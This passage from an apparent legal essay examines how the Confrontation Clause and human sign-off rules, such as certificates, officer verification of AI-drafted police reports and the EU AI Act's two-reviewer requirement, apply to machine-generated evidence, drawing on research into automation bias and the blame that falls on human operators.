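As of 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court had not decided how the Confrontation Clause applies to automated statements. In 2022, Wakefield's lawyer asked the Court to take up the related question of whether the Clause requires disclosure of the source code of AI software that interprets DNA (Hug, 2022, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

Facial recognition may take longer than DNA software to reach the justices. Police often treat a match as a lead and then ask an eyewitness to identify the suspect, so the jury may hear only from the eyewitness. The defence can question her about what she saw, but the program's part in choosing the suspect goes largely unexamined. If a prosecutor offered the match itself as evidence, the reasoning of *Washington* and *Lizarraga-Tirado* would favour admitting it without a witness to testify about the program's work.

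The more immediate sign of change concerns *Crawford* itself. In March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Cid Franklin, who had objected to the use of a statement made to an agency that advises courts on bail. Howe reported for SCOTUSblog that Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch suggested the Court might need to rethink its confrontation cases. In *Franklin v. New York*, Alito complained that the phrase "testimonial statements" continues to confuse courts, lawyers and scholars. He thought the Court should reconsider *Crawford*, though he accepted that it might reaffirm the decision.

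Gorsuch wrote in *Franklin* that the primary-purpose test had come about by accident, and that what matters is whether the government is using a witness's statement in place of live testimony. On that view, it would not matter that ShotSpotter's reviewer was responding to an emergency, and Weeden would have had a strong claim to question her. But Gorsuch's approach still requires a witness, and one definition he suggested in *Smith*, "a person who gives or furnishes evidence", would exclude a chromatograph, just as the hearsay rules do.

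Other changes could make a human witness less important. Thomas already confines the Clause largely to formal materials such as affidavits and confessions, so an unsigned printout might fall outside it, unless a court found that the authorities had kept it informal to evade the Clause. Coleman would extend that exception to automation. A return to something like *Ohio v. Roberts* would let prosecutors argue that a well-tested program is reliable enough to need no witness. Alito has not called for this, but he wrote in *Smith* that the majority had inflicted a "crippling wound on modern evidence law" by limiting what experts may repeat.

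It takes four votes for the Supreme Court to hear a case. Two justices have openly called for reconsideration, but that does not make it likely soon, and they may want different things.

### The European right to examine witnesses

Article 6(3)(d) of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone charged with a criminal offence the right "to examine or have examined witnesses against him". The European Court of Human Rights treats this right as one part of a fair trial. In *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011), it held that even a decisive statement from an absent witness need not make a trial unfair if the safeguards are strong enough. It found no violation where a doctor's accuser had died before the trial, but found one where a frightened witness to a stabbing had stayed away. In *Schatschaschwili v. Germany* (2015), it added that the lack of a good reason for a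 witness's absence weighs heavily against the state but does not automatically make the trial unfair. An American court applying *Crawford* would not weigh safeguards this way once it had found a statement testimonial.

The European approach is less generous to the defendant when a human accuser is absent, but it still covers machine evidence that has no human declarant. In *Georgios Papageorgiou v. Greece* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights applied Article 6(3)(d) to a fraud conviction that rested largely on computer records and copies of cheques whose originals the Greek courts never examined. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), a teacher's conviction for belonging to a terrorist organisation depended decisively on data showing that he had used an encrypted messaging app called ByLock. The Court found the trial unfair under the general right to a fair hearing in Article 6(1),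 because he had no real opportunity to challenge the data and the Turkish courts had not properly answered his requests for access to the raw material and an independent examination of it. Both judgments concerned access to the evidence, so neither establishes that the state must call an engineer or analyst to be questioned about a machine's output.

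## Choosing which human must testify

A court that insisted on a human witness for a machine's accusation would have to decide which human. Coleman calls his solution the proximate witness approach. A judge would apply it in four steps:

1. Decide whether the machine's statement is testimonial. If it is not, the Confrontation Clause does not require a witness.
2. If it is, look for the closest suitable human, or for several people if nobody can speak for the whole process.
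3. Check that questioning them would give the defendant an adequate opportunity for cross-examination.
4. Exclude the statement if nobody suitable exists.

There is always a closest person, even if she knows almost nothing, so much depends on how much a witness must know to be suitable. Coleman sets no threshold, which he expects to vary with the technology, and leaves the question to later research. He points out that the Clause guarantees an effective opportunity to question a witness, not a perfect one, and that courts may accept witnesses who have lost part of their memory. A lawyer can also gain something by making a witness admit in front of the jury that she doesn't know. But the comparison with memory loss is imperfect, because Melvin Porter, who claimed in *Green* that LSD had made him forget where he got his marijuana, had made the earlier statement himself, whereas an engineer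 who cannot explain a match may never have known anything about it.

Coleman proposes four principles for choosing the witness. Involvement is the part a person played in creating or operating the technology, or in producing the evidence in the particular case. Knowledge covers the technology, the laboratory and its procedures, including how often they go wrong. Representativeness is how far one person can speak for all the machines, all the stages of the process and the other people who might have testified. Responsibility means being in charge of the process, the staff or the evidence in the case, though not necessarily legally liable.

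The involvement principle is meant partly to discourage laboratories from sending professional witnesses who know nothing about the case. The representativeness principle is meant partly to stop them from sending someone with a minor role to answer for a long and complicated process. Coleman prefers principles to a fixed rule because both the technology and the case law will change. He would still let courts name a usual witness for each type of evidence, give some principles more weight than others, or require one witness to satisfy all four.

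### The automated DNA laboratory

In Coleman's imagined homicide case, where robots, drones and software do all the work, at least four people might still testify.

| Witness | Could answer | Probably could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the matching software | How the program weighs the data, how it performed in tests, which mistakes she has corrected | Whether this sample was contaminated, or whether the laboratory used the program as she intended |
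| Engineer who maintains the robots | When he last cleaned and calibrated them, and what faults they have had | What the match means, or how often the software is wrong |
| Head of the laboratory | What the procedures are, who checks the machines, what happens after an error | What happened in this case, unless she has looked into it |
| Analyst who reviews and adopts the report | What she checked, why she accepted this match, what would have made her reject it | How the developer built the program, or what went wrong earlier without leaving a trace in the data |

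The developer knows the system well but did her work before the crime. Coleman doubts that people involved only beforehand are well placed to testify about the report's conclusion, the statement that most directly accuses the defendant.

The engineer may be a more important witness than he seems. A footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) describes a Colorado laboratory that produced at least 206 flawed blood-alcohol readings over three years because an analyst used the wrong amount of a chemical that the machine needs for comparison. If a robot had been dispensing that chemical, whoever maintained the robot would have been the person most likely to know about the fault. Coleman would let someone who helped design the collecting robots, and who is responsible for running and maintaining them, testify about any testimonial statements they make. He also considers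 a drone, whose delivery of a sample could be taken as an assertion that the sample came from the crime scene. Making somebody watch the flight would be pointless, so he suggests calling an engineer, though a court might well decide that the delivery is not testimony.

The head of a laboratory is responsible for all its work but may not have observed any of it. Coleman nevertheless includes her among the usual witnesses that courts might name for automated DNA tests, along with the people who supervise the process or control its quality. She would resemble Gerasimos Razatos, the surrogate witness whom the Court rejected in *Bullcoming*. He conceded that only someone who watches an analyst's work can know whether the analyst followed the protocol in every instance.

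Coleman distinguishes a surrogate, who replaces a better witness, from a proximate witness, who is the best one there is. The laboratory head is the best witness only because the laboratory chose not to assign an analyst to the case. If courts accept her whenever no analyst took part, a laboratory can avoid calling an analyst by not using one. As a remedy, Coleman suggests giving involvement extra weight so that laboratories have a reason to include people in the process.

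In his worked example, Coleman goes further and suggests that the Clause could require an analyst to review the report after the language model has drafted it. She would need enough time, support and information, and the authority to overrule the software. She would then reject the match or adopt it as the laboratory's own work, and the prosecution would have to call her to testify. She would be a more representative witness if she had also watched the samples go in and monitored the analysis. Coleman accepts the risk that seeing the software's answer first will sway her, because he thinks the Clause guarantees a way to confront an accusation, not the accuracy of the accusation.

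Under current law, reviewing another person's test may not be enough to testify about it. Law360's *Prosecutors, Defense Face Confrontation Crisis After Smith* (2025) describes the case of Elana Gordon, a lawyer accused of passing strips laced with an opioid medication to a prisoner. The analyst who tested the strips had left the laboratory by the trial three years later, so a supervisor who had thoroughly reviewed the work testified instead. In September 2025 the highest court in Massachusetts overturned the conviction. Some versions of this problem remain unsettled. The UNC School of Government's *Smith v. Arizona and So Many Unanswered Questions* reports that after *Smith*, trial judges wanted to know whether a supervisor could testify if she had reviewed the test at the time, as laboratory rules required.

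Coleman's reviewing analyst would do for a machine roughly what Gordon's supervisor did for a colleague. The defence could have questioned the colleague but could not question a machine, so an automated laboratory could more easily replace a reviewing analyst who resigned before the trial.

### What it costs to produce a witness

Forensic laboratories have some experience of a witness requirement, because *Melendez-Diaz* obliged prosecutors to produce analysts from 2009. Between September and mid-November of that year, drug analysts in Roanoke, Virginia, received 13 subpoenas from the most distant parts of their region. They spent 74 hours out of the office and travelled 2,600 miles, but testified only twice, for ten minutes in total, and the defence never questioned them (Cooper, 2009, *Prosecutors, analysts deal with Melendez-Diaz fallout*). In Massachusetts, police laboratories received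 more than 1,000 subpoenas, and the health department's backlog grew so large that it sent the police some of its drug testing, according to the Boston radio station WBUR (2011).

The justices in *Bullcoming* disagreed about how much of a burden testifying placed on analysts. In dissent, Justice Anthony Kennedy reported that subpoenas for New Mexico's analysts in drink-driving cases had risen 71 per cent in two years, to 1,600, which meant eight or nine every working day. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg answered that he had counted subpoenas, not testimony, and that some prosecutors summoned every analyst with any connection to a blood sample. Only Scalia joined that part of her opinion. *Constitutional Faces the Aftermath of Bulcomming v New Mexico* (Blackman, 2011) quotes a news report that the New Mexico laboratory's average time to report a result rose from 44 days in February 2010 to 90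 the following year. But the laboratory had also lost staff, could not hire replacements and was receiving 15 per cent more samples, so court appearances cannot explain the whole delay.

Figures for actual testimony are much lower. In Michigan, analysts testified on 0.7 per cent of tests in 2006 and 1 per cent in 2010, a rise of roughly 40 per cent from a very low level. Kennedy also cited Los Angeles, where ten police toxicologists spent 782 hours at 261 court appearances in a year. That is three hours per appearance and about two working weeks per toxicologist.

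Much of the waste seems to have come from poor scheduling. WUNC's *Two Surprising Solutions For The Backlog At The NC State Crime Lab* reports that analysts in North Carolina sometimes crossed the state for a trial and found the case was already over. A working group there proposed keeping the laboratory informed about cases and telling judges when an analyst had arrived, so that the analyst could testify early and go back to work. Video links would save more travel, but Coleman thinks current technology is unlikely to satisfy a defendant's interest in facing a human being.

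Many states avoid unnecessary appearances with notice-and-demand statutes. The prosecution tells the defence that it intends to use a forensic report, and can use it without the analyst's testimony unless the defence demands the analyst within a fixed period. The Supreme Court indicated in *Melendez-Diaz* that simple versions of these laws are acceptable. The ABA Journal explained that Virginia's law was different because it admitted the report and left the defendant to summon the analyst at the state's expense. That put the risk of the analyst failing to appear on the defendant, whereas a true notice-and-demand law puts it on the prosecution.

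Kennedy thought good defence lawyers would always demand that the analyst testify, if only because she might be ill or in another courtroom and the evidence would then be excluded. Michigan's figures suggest that they rarely do. A defendant who says he didn't know the bag contained cocaine gains nothing from a chemist's testimony that it did. However, defendants might contest an unfamiliar AI system far more often than a drug test.

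Coleman also suggests that a laboratory could run its automated process without planning for a witness, then repeat the test with an analyst present in the few cases where a defendant demands a witness. In *Smith*, the substitute expert admitted that retesting the drugs would have taken less than three hours. RTI International's *Forensic Testimony, Smith v. Arizona* lists the limits of retesting. The first test may have used up the sample, the laboratory may have a backlog, and the median cost of a forensic report ranges from $66 to $17,971 depending on the discipline and the laboratory.

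Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 automated tests a year and has to produce a witness for 1 per cent of them, about the rate in Michigan. If a repeat test takes three hours and a court appearance another three, the 100 cases would take 600 hours, or about a third of one analyst's working year. Having an analyst review every report for half an hour instead would take 5,000 hours.

Under the cheaper plan, almost everyone accused on the basis of a machine's report would face a report that no human has examined. The opinions in *Bullcoming* repeat an estimate that nearly 95 per cent of convictions in American courts come from guilty pleas. A defendant may rely on the unexamined report when deciding whether to plead guilty, and the right to a witness helps him only if the prospect of a trial makes somebody examine the report before he pleads. Reviewing every report would protect him better, provided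 that the reviews are genuine.

Retesting can also catch problems that questioning misses. Annie Dookhan, a Massachusetts chemist who faked drug tests, testified about 150 times in the three years before her arrest, and defence lawyers never exposed her. *I Messed Up Bad* (2014) uses her case to argue for retesting over cross-examination. An honest colleague could have discovered the fraud by testing the same samples. But running the same software twice would repeat any mistake in its design.

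Finally, Coleman proposes certifying systems in advance. Before a laboratory used a new system, it or the manufacturer could ask a neutral body to confirm that the system met the courts' standards for human witnesses. Judges would not have to accept the certificate, though they might come to give it weight. The courts would first have to set clear standards, and no certificate could guarantee that the planned witness would still work at the laboratory when the case came to trial.

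### When nobody knows enough

The DNA laboratory is a favourable example for Coleman, because a trained analyst can look at the data and decide whether she believes the match. Other systems divide the work so finely that nobody can do this, and even ordinary laboratories come close. Kennedy noted in *Bullcoming* that as many as seven analysts may work on one blood sample and up to 40 on a DNA analysis. He thought the U.S. Supreme Court had left itself a choice between making confrontation a formality and making it unworkable.

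With software, Nissenbaum's problem of many hands extends to the people who gathered the training data, wrote the code, chose the model and bought the system. This makes it hard to choose a witness, because knowledge is divided among them as well as blame. For example, the team that trained a face-matching program may know that it performs badly on pictures taken at night, while the police officer who used it knows that this picture was taken at night. Each could testify truthfully without the jury learning that the match is unreliable. Calling both of them helps only if the lawyer thinks to ask each one about lighting.

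Coleman would allow several witnesses in complex cases, but he does not say who should combine their knowledge. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* offers one possibility by including government officials who buy data-driven systems among those a society might make accountable. An official who knew she would have to defend a purchase in court would have reason to ask about night-time pictures before signing the contract. The article also cites Nissenbaum's warning that developers excuse their errors as "bugs", an unavoidable part of software. A lawyer who hears this excuse from a witness can ask how many errors the company has found and whether any could have affected this result.

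A laboratory might also make one person its regular witness. Under Coleman's scheme she would have to review the reports she defends, so she would be involved in every case. But prosecutors told the justices in *Bullcoming* that the average blood-alcohol analyst in California processes 3,220 cases a year, or about 13 every working day. At that rate, as Cheng and Nunn warned, she would be testifying from the file. Her testimony would help only if the file recorded what she checked and any doubts she had.

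The software may also have changed by then. If the company has updated the model, error rates for the new version are weak evidence about the old one, and if the company has withdrawn it, nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions. Coleman notes that retesting requires rules for preserving samples and data. For software, the laboratory would also have to preserve the version and its settings, which it could not do alone if the model ran on the company's computers. Running a newer version would produce a new finding, and if it disagreed with the old one, the defence would want to know about both.

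A neural network poses a harder problem, because even its developer may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Coleman observes that confrontation does not reveal what happens inside human minds either, although he thinks machines might warrant closer scrutiny because jurors understand them less well. An eyewitness cannot explain how she recognises a face, but a lawyer can ask how far away she was and whether it was dark. For a face-matching network, the lawyer can ask how clear the picture was and how often the network is wrong about similar pictures. A witness can answer without knowing how the network reached its result, but only if someone has tested it on such pictures. Coleman hopes that clear rules about witnesses would encourage manufacturers to supply this information, because police forces want systems whose results they can use at trial.

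An analyst who can do the task herself can go further. She can compare the two faces, or read the DNA data, and form her own opinion. She can't do this when the program does something no person can do, as TrueAllele did with the amplifier cord in *Wakefield*. She could then adopt the result only because the program has a good record. A court that insisted on her independent judgment would have to exclude software results whenever the software can do more than people can.

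### A witness who speaks for the organisation

Rule 30(b)(6) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party to a lawsuit question an organisation whose knowledge is scattered among its staff. The party names the company or government agency as the witness and describes the subjects it wants to ask about. The organisation must then choose one or more people to testify on its behalf at a deposition, which is sworn questioning before the trial. They must give the information that the organisation knows or can reasonably obtain, so they cannot simply answer that another department deals with the matter.

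Coleman mentions the rule only as a warning that a proximate witness should not be like a detached or badly informed company representative. But the duty to prepare would help a defendant. The defendant's lawyer could list as subjects the software's version, settings, error rates and every correction since the test, and the organisation would have to collect the answers. In the face-matching example, if the lawyer had listed lighting, the company's representative would have to find out how the program performs at night.

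The arrangement would not transfer easily to a criminal trial. If a laboratory's representative told the jury that an engineer said he had recalibrated the robot that morning, she would be repeating an absent person's statement, much as Longoni did with Rast's notes in *Smith*. If the statement was testimonial, the defence could insist on hearing from the engineer. The representative could more safely describe how the laboratory usually works, which Kagan thought Longoni could properly have done. The organisation also chooses its own representative, and might prefer someone who reveals little.

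Prosecutors and defence lawyers could still use this kind of questioning before trial to find out who knows what. The analyst who adopted the match could then testify, along with the engineer or the developer if the answers showed that the result depended on their work. Richard Friedman, the law professor whose account of testimony Clark supported, suggested to Law360 that prosecutors depose analysts early and let the defence cross-examine them, since the deposition would probably be admissible if the analyst was unavailable later. The case for an early deposition is stronger when the software may be gone before the trial, because the lawyers could ask the witness to run it again in front of them.

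## Human sign-off and certificates in place of testimony

Bringing an analyst to court is expensive and defendants rarely insist on it, so lawmakers have often accepted a signed statement instead. Someone examines the output, or the machine that produced it, and signs the statement before anyone relies on the output. The signer may certify that a file is an exact copy, that a computer was working, or that a police report is true.

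| Rule | Who signs or checks | What that person vouches for | Does the rule bring that person to court? | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 902(13) | A "qualified person" | The system produces accurate results | No | The party must prove the record genuine in another way, often through a witness |
| US Rule 902(14) | A "qualified person" | The copy matches the original | No | As above |
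| India, section 63 | The person in charge of the device or activity, and an expert | How the record was produced and whether the computer was working | No | Courts disagree about whether the party can repair the omission |
| California SB 524 | The officer who prepared the report | She reviewed it and the facts are true | No, but she is often a witness anyway | The statute sets no penalty |
| Utah S.B. 180 | The author of the report | She read and reviewed it for accuracy | No, but she is often a witness anyway | The agency may discipline her |
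| Colorado's facial recognition law | A trained reviewer | The agency's decision | No | The agency has broken the law |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Two competent people | The identification | No | The user may not act on the identification |

### Certificates for electronic records

Until December 2017, a party who wanted to show an American federal jury a web page or the contents of a phone usually had to call someone to testify that the material was genuine. The committee in charge of the rules thought this often wasted money, because the other side often concedes the point before the witness testifies or doesn't challenge the testimony (committee notes to *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2016). It therefore added two provisions that let a qualified person certify the material in writing instead.

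Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. The lawyer Gregory Joseph gives the examples of a website's contents, data from an app, and a security system's log of people entering and leaving. The signer certifies that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies, which the signer usually checks by comparing hash values, strings of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. If the original and the copy have the same hash value, they are almost certainly identical. The signer certifies that she compared the values. Under both provisions, the party must notify the other side in advance, and the certificate must contain everything a witness would have had to say.

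The certificate proves only that the material is authentic. In the committee's example, a certificate establishes that a spreadsheet came from the computer, but the other side can still argue that its figures are unreliable. A criminal defendant can also still assert his right to confront a witness. In *Melendez-Diaz*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a clerk may certify a copy of an existing record, but it would not let an analyst use a certificate to create a new record as evidence against the defendant.

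This protection weakens if no analyst is involved. Courts that follow *Washington* hold that a machine's output is not a person's statement. An engineer could then certify that a DNA program produces accurate results, and the defendant would have nobody to question about the match unless he persuaded the judge that the certificate was testimonial.

Some judges have rejected certificates that contained too little information. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, describes *United States v. Gogic*, in which prosecutors wanted to use spreadsheets of encrypted messages that had allegedly been decrypted and organised with AI. In 2025 a New York judge declined to admit the spreadsheets in advance because the government's certificate did nothing to establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. In *Magee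 v. Noe* (2023), a Mississippi court rejected certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements because they did not address the system's accuracy.

These decisions gave the parties a reason to say more about the machine, but they may have confused reliability with authenticity. Daniel Capra, the law professor who is reporter to the federal evidence committee, noted that the *Gogic* court had arguably done so. The committee wants to deal with reliability separately, through a proposed Rule 707 for AI output offered without an expert witness. Under the version it adopted in May 2026, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The expert would have to satisfy the judge that the evidence is admissible, so jurors might see the output without hearing from her.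 The rule cannot take effect before December 2029.

India has gone further by generally requiring a certificate for electronic records that are not originals. The rule is in section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam 2023, the evidence statute that replaced India's 1872 Act and its section 65B. An expert must sign the certificate, along with the person in charge of the computer or of the activity it was used for. According to the India Code text, the certificate may describe how the computer produced the record and confirm that the computer was used regularly and was working properly, or that any fault did not affect the record. The signers need only state these things to the best of their knowledge and belief.

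That last provision makes the certificate easy to sign honestly but a weak check. The operator who ran the fraud program saw no error message, so she could certify in good faith that her computer was working, but she could not have noticed a mistake in the program's design. England required a comparable assurance about computers in criminal cases until it repealed the rule in 2000.

In the new form, the party fills in Part A, which includes the record's hash value, and the expert signs Part B. The Pune Bar Association argued that this was too much to ask of ordinary litigants, and that the government had authorised only a handful of bodies to act as experts. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of India rejected the challenge in *Pune Bar Association v. Union of India*. It reasoned that electronic records are easy to alter, that AI and deepfakes have made the problem worse, and that the hash value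 and the expert's signature both help to show that a record is genuine. It indicated that a judge might accept other people with proven skill in computer forensics as experts, but left the question open. An earlier Madras High Court ruling that recognised only examiners notified by the government no longer binds other courts.

Sulaiman (2025), in *Expert Certificates, BSA, and Electronic Evidence*, doubts that the expert adds much, because the expert's part of the certificate (Part B) asks for the same information as Part A. A second signature would be useful if the expert recalculated the hash value herself, but that would show only that nobody had changed the file, not whether a fraud flag recorded in it was correct.

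Indian courts have not settled what happens if the certificate is missing. In 2020 the Supreme Court held in *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar* that the certificate is a condition of admitting the record. But Sulaiman traces a second line of decisions that treats the certificate as a matter of how a party proves the record, and in July 2025 the Kerala High Court called the certificate's absence "only a curable defect." Under that view, a defendant who does not object when the prosecution produces the record may be unable to object on appeal.

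Even the stricter view allows exceptions. Legal Service India's *Analysis of Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v/s Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal Case* explains that someone can bring the original laptop or phone to court and testify about what is on it. A party who cannot get a certificate can ask the judge to order the relevant person to provide one. For original devices, Indian law thus accepts a witness in place of the certificate, the reverse of the American arrangement.

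### Signing a report that software wrote

Police officers can now have software draft their reports from body-camera recordings. These drafts may contain accusations the officer did not write, so the obvious safeguard is to require the officer to adopt them. Utah was the first to do so. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires any police record containing AI-generated material to include a disclaimer and a certificate from its author that she has read and reviewed it for accuracy. An officer who breaks her agency's AI policy may face discipline.

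California's law requires more. Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026), in *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, give its starting date as 1 January 2026 and interpret the officer's signature as a way of keeping the officer responsible. According to *California SB 524*, the copy of the law in the AGORA database of AI laws, the officer must verify that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The report must name each AI program used and prominently state that AI wrote all or part of it. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings the software drew on.

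Suppose a suspect says "I never hit him" and the software, working from a noisy recording, writes that he admitted hitting the victim. The officer was there, so she may well remember the denial and correct the sentence. If she signs without noticing the error, the defence can compare the first draft with the final report and see that she left the sentence unchanged. The lawyer can then play the recording and ask her why she verified the admission after hearing him deny it.

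Without the first draft, the lawyer would have trouble showing where the sentence came from. The digital-rights group EFF, which supported the bill, complained that police report-writing software was built in a way that hides which parts an officer wrote and which came from AI. An officer could therefore blame the software for her own false statement, or claim to remember something the software had supplied.

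Under the California law, a draft does not count as an officer's statement. This is fair to an officer who corrects the software, because nobody can say she changed her story. But it also means the accusation depends entirely on her signature. If the first draft and the final report are identical, either the software made no mistakes or she did not look for them, and the law does not require the agency to record how long she spent reading.

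Neither state's law gives the defendant a right to question the officer. In a contested trial she will often testify anyway, so her signature supplements her testimony. In the many cases that end in a guilty plea, her report may be the only account of the arrest that anyone reads. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association made a similar point in a California State Senate press release, saying that "police narratives become the default truth". A genuine check before the report goes out would also protect defendants who plead guilty.

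### Cameras, faces and the person who confirms the match

Traffic cameras gave governments an early chance to try human review on a large scale. In New York City, state law lets a city technician inspect red-light camera pictures and swear a certificate, which counts as evidence of the violation unless the car's owner rebuts it. The stakes are low because the penalty is a modest fine that does not count as a conviction.

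In California a red-light ticket can be more expensive, and an officer may come to court. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), an investigator from the Inglewood police testified about pictures of Carmen Goldsmith's car taken by a private company's equipment. He could explain how the system worked in general, but he had not seen the car enter the junction and knew no more about the event than anyone else who looked at the pictures. The California Supreme Court held that the images and the data printed on them were not hearsay, and that the prosecution did not need a technician from the company.

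A reviewer with only the pictures can still catch some errors. *The Baltimore Sun* reported in 2012 that Baltimore had fined the owner of a Mazda for speeding although the images showed the car stopped at a red light with its brake lights on. A careful reviewer could have rejected that citation. A year earlier, the city had discovered that about 2,000 red-light citations carried the signature of an officer who had supposedly examined them but had died months before they were sent.

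A face match is harder to check by eye, because the software picks out people who resemble each other. Coleman quotes Colorado's statute, which requires "meaningful human review" when an agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. The statute defines the reviewer as someone trained in the system who has the authority to change the decision. It does not specify how much time the reviewer needs or what evidence besides the match the reviewer must consider. A police force might argue that the software only supplied a lead and that a detective made the decision, in which case the detective's judgment would count as the review.

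The European Union's AI Act is more detailed. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, the user may not act on the result until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

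Two people need not check an identification by police, migration, border or asylum authorities if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception covers many of the uses in which a false match does the most damage. The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Article 14 gives the person identified no right to question either reviewer.

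### How much a reviewer changes

The fraud program from an earlier section flagged 2,880 claims, of which 900 were fraudulent and 1,980 were honest, so 31 per cent of the flags were right. Suppose the agency has a reviewer sign off each flag before a letter goes out. If she approves 98 per cent of the correct flags and 95 per cent of the wrong ones, 882 fraudulent and 1,881 honest claimants receive letters. With her review, 32 per cent of the letters are right, compared with 31 per cent without it.

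A reviewer who approves the same 98 per cent of correct flags but rejects 90 per cent of the wrong ones sends letters to 882 fraudulent and 198 honest claimants, so 82 per cent of the letters are right. Claimants see the same signature in both cases.

| Who reviews the flags | Fraudulent claimants accused | Honest claimants accused | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
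| One reviewer who approves 95% of wrong flags | 882 | 1,881 | 32% |
| Two such reviewers, each deciding independently | 864 | 1,787 | 33% |
| One reviewer who approves 10% of wrong flags | 882 | 198 | 82% |
| Two such reviewers, each deciding independently | 864 | 20 | 98% |

The table helps explain why the European rule requires two people to check a match separately. Two careful reviewers who each start from the evidence catch nearly everything, but if both are careless, the second adds little. The calculation for two reviewers assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If the second reviewer can see that the first approved the flag, or if the same blurred photograph misleads both, the second check catches far fewer errors than calculated.

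A strict reviewer does not necessarily make accusations more accurate either. If she rejected half of all flags at random, 450 fraudulent and 990 honest claimants would receive letters. Fewer honest people would be accused, but the share of correct accusations would still be 31 per cent. A reviewer who did worse than random, approving 60 per cent of the correct flags and 70 per cent of the wrong ones, would lower that share to 28 per cent.

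A low rejection rate, often cited as proof of rubber-stamping, can also result from careful review of flags that are mostly correct. In the first example the reviewer rejects 117 of 2,880 flags, or 4 per cent. If 2,850 of the flags had been correct, the careful reviewer would have rejected only 84, or 3 per cent. To distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping, the agency would have to know how many of the rejected and approved flags were wrong. It could learn this, for instance, by secretly including some claims it had already checked and found honest.

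### Evidence on automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated the problem in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without it. Both groups had working instruments that showed what was happening. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Some students also followed the aid's instructions when the instruments contradicted them.

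Governments nevertheless continued to rely on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies may even do harm, because having a human reviewer makes a faulty system easier to justify. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before adopting it. By that standard, someone who proposes to sign off 2,880 fraud flags would first have to show that she can tell honest claims from fraudulent ones.

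Later research supports part of his argument. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Their choices were less gender-biased when the fair system advised them, but their own prejudices still affected those choices.

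Public officials do not always defer to machines. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The researchers gave participants advice that conflicted with other information, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whatever its source. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that they had become more careful after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud.

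These results complicate the usual account of automation bias, because a reviewer may defer to a human colleague as readily as to software. If so, replacing the program with an analyst would not make her more critical. But the Dutch experiments measured people's responses to brief written cases, and a caseworker who has seen the program give 500 plausible answers in a row may trust it more than someone new to it.

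The AI Act addresses automation bias mainly by asking developers to help reviewers stay aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this puts too much of the burden on developers and neglects the conditions in which people use the system. Awareness of the bias does little for a reviewer who has two minutes for each case and no evidence except the program's answer.

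Reviewers had more information in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score and decide whether to open an investigation. A technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though departing from it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

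### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot catch mistakes may still be held responsible for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technological system's reputation, even though the operator had little control over what the system did.

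One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators for failing to understand what was happening. Elish argues that people assign responsibility this way because they assume that whoever is at the controls is in control.

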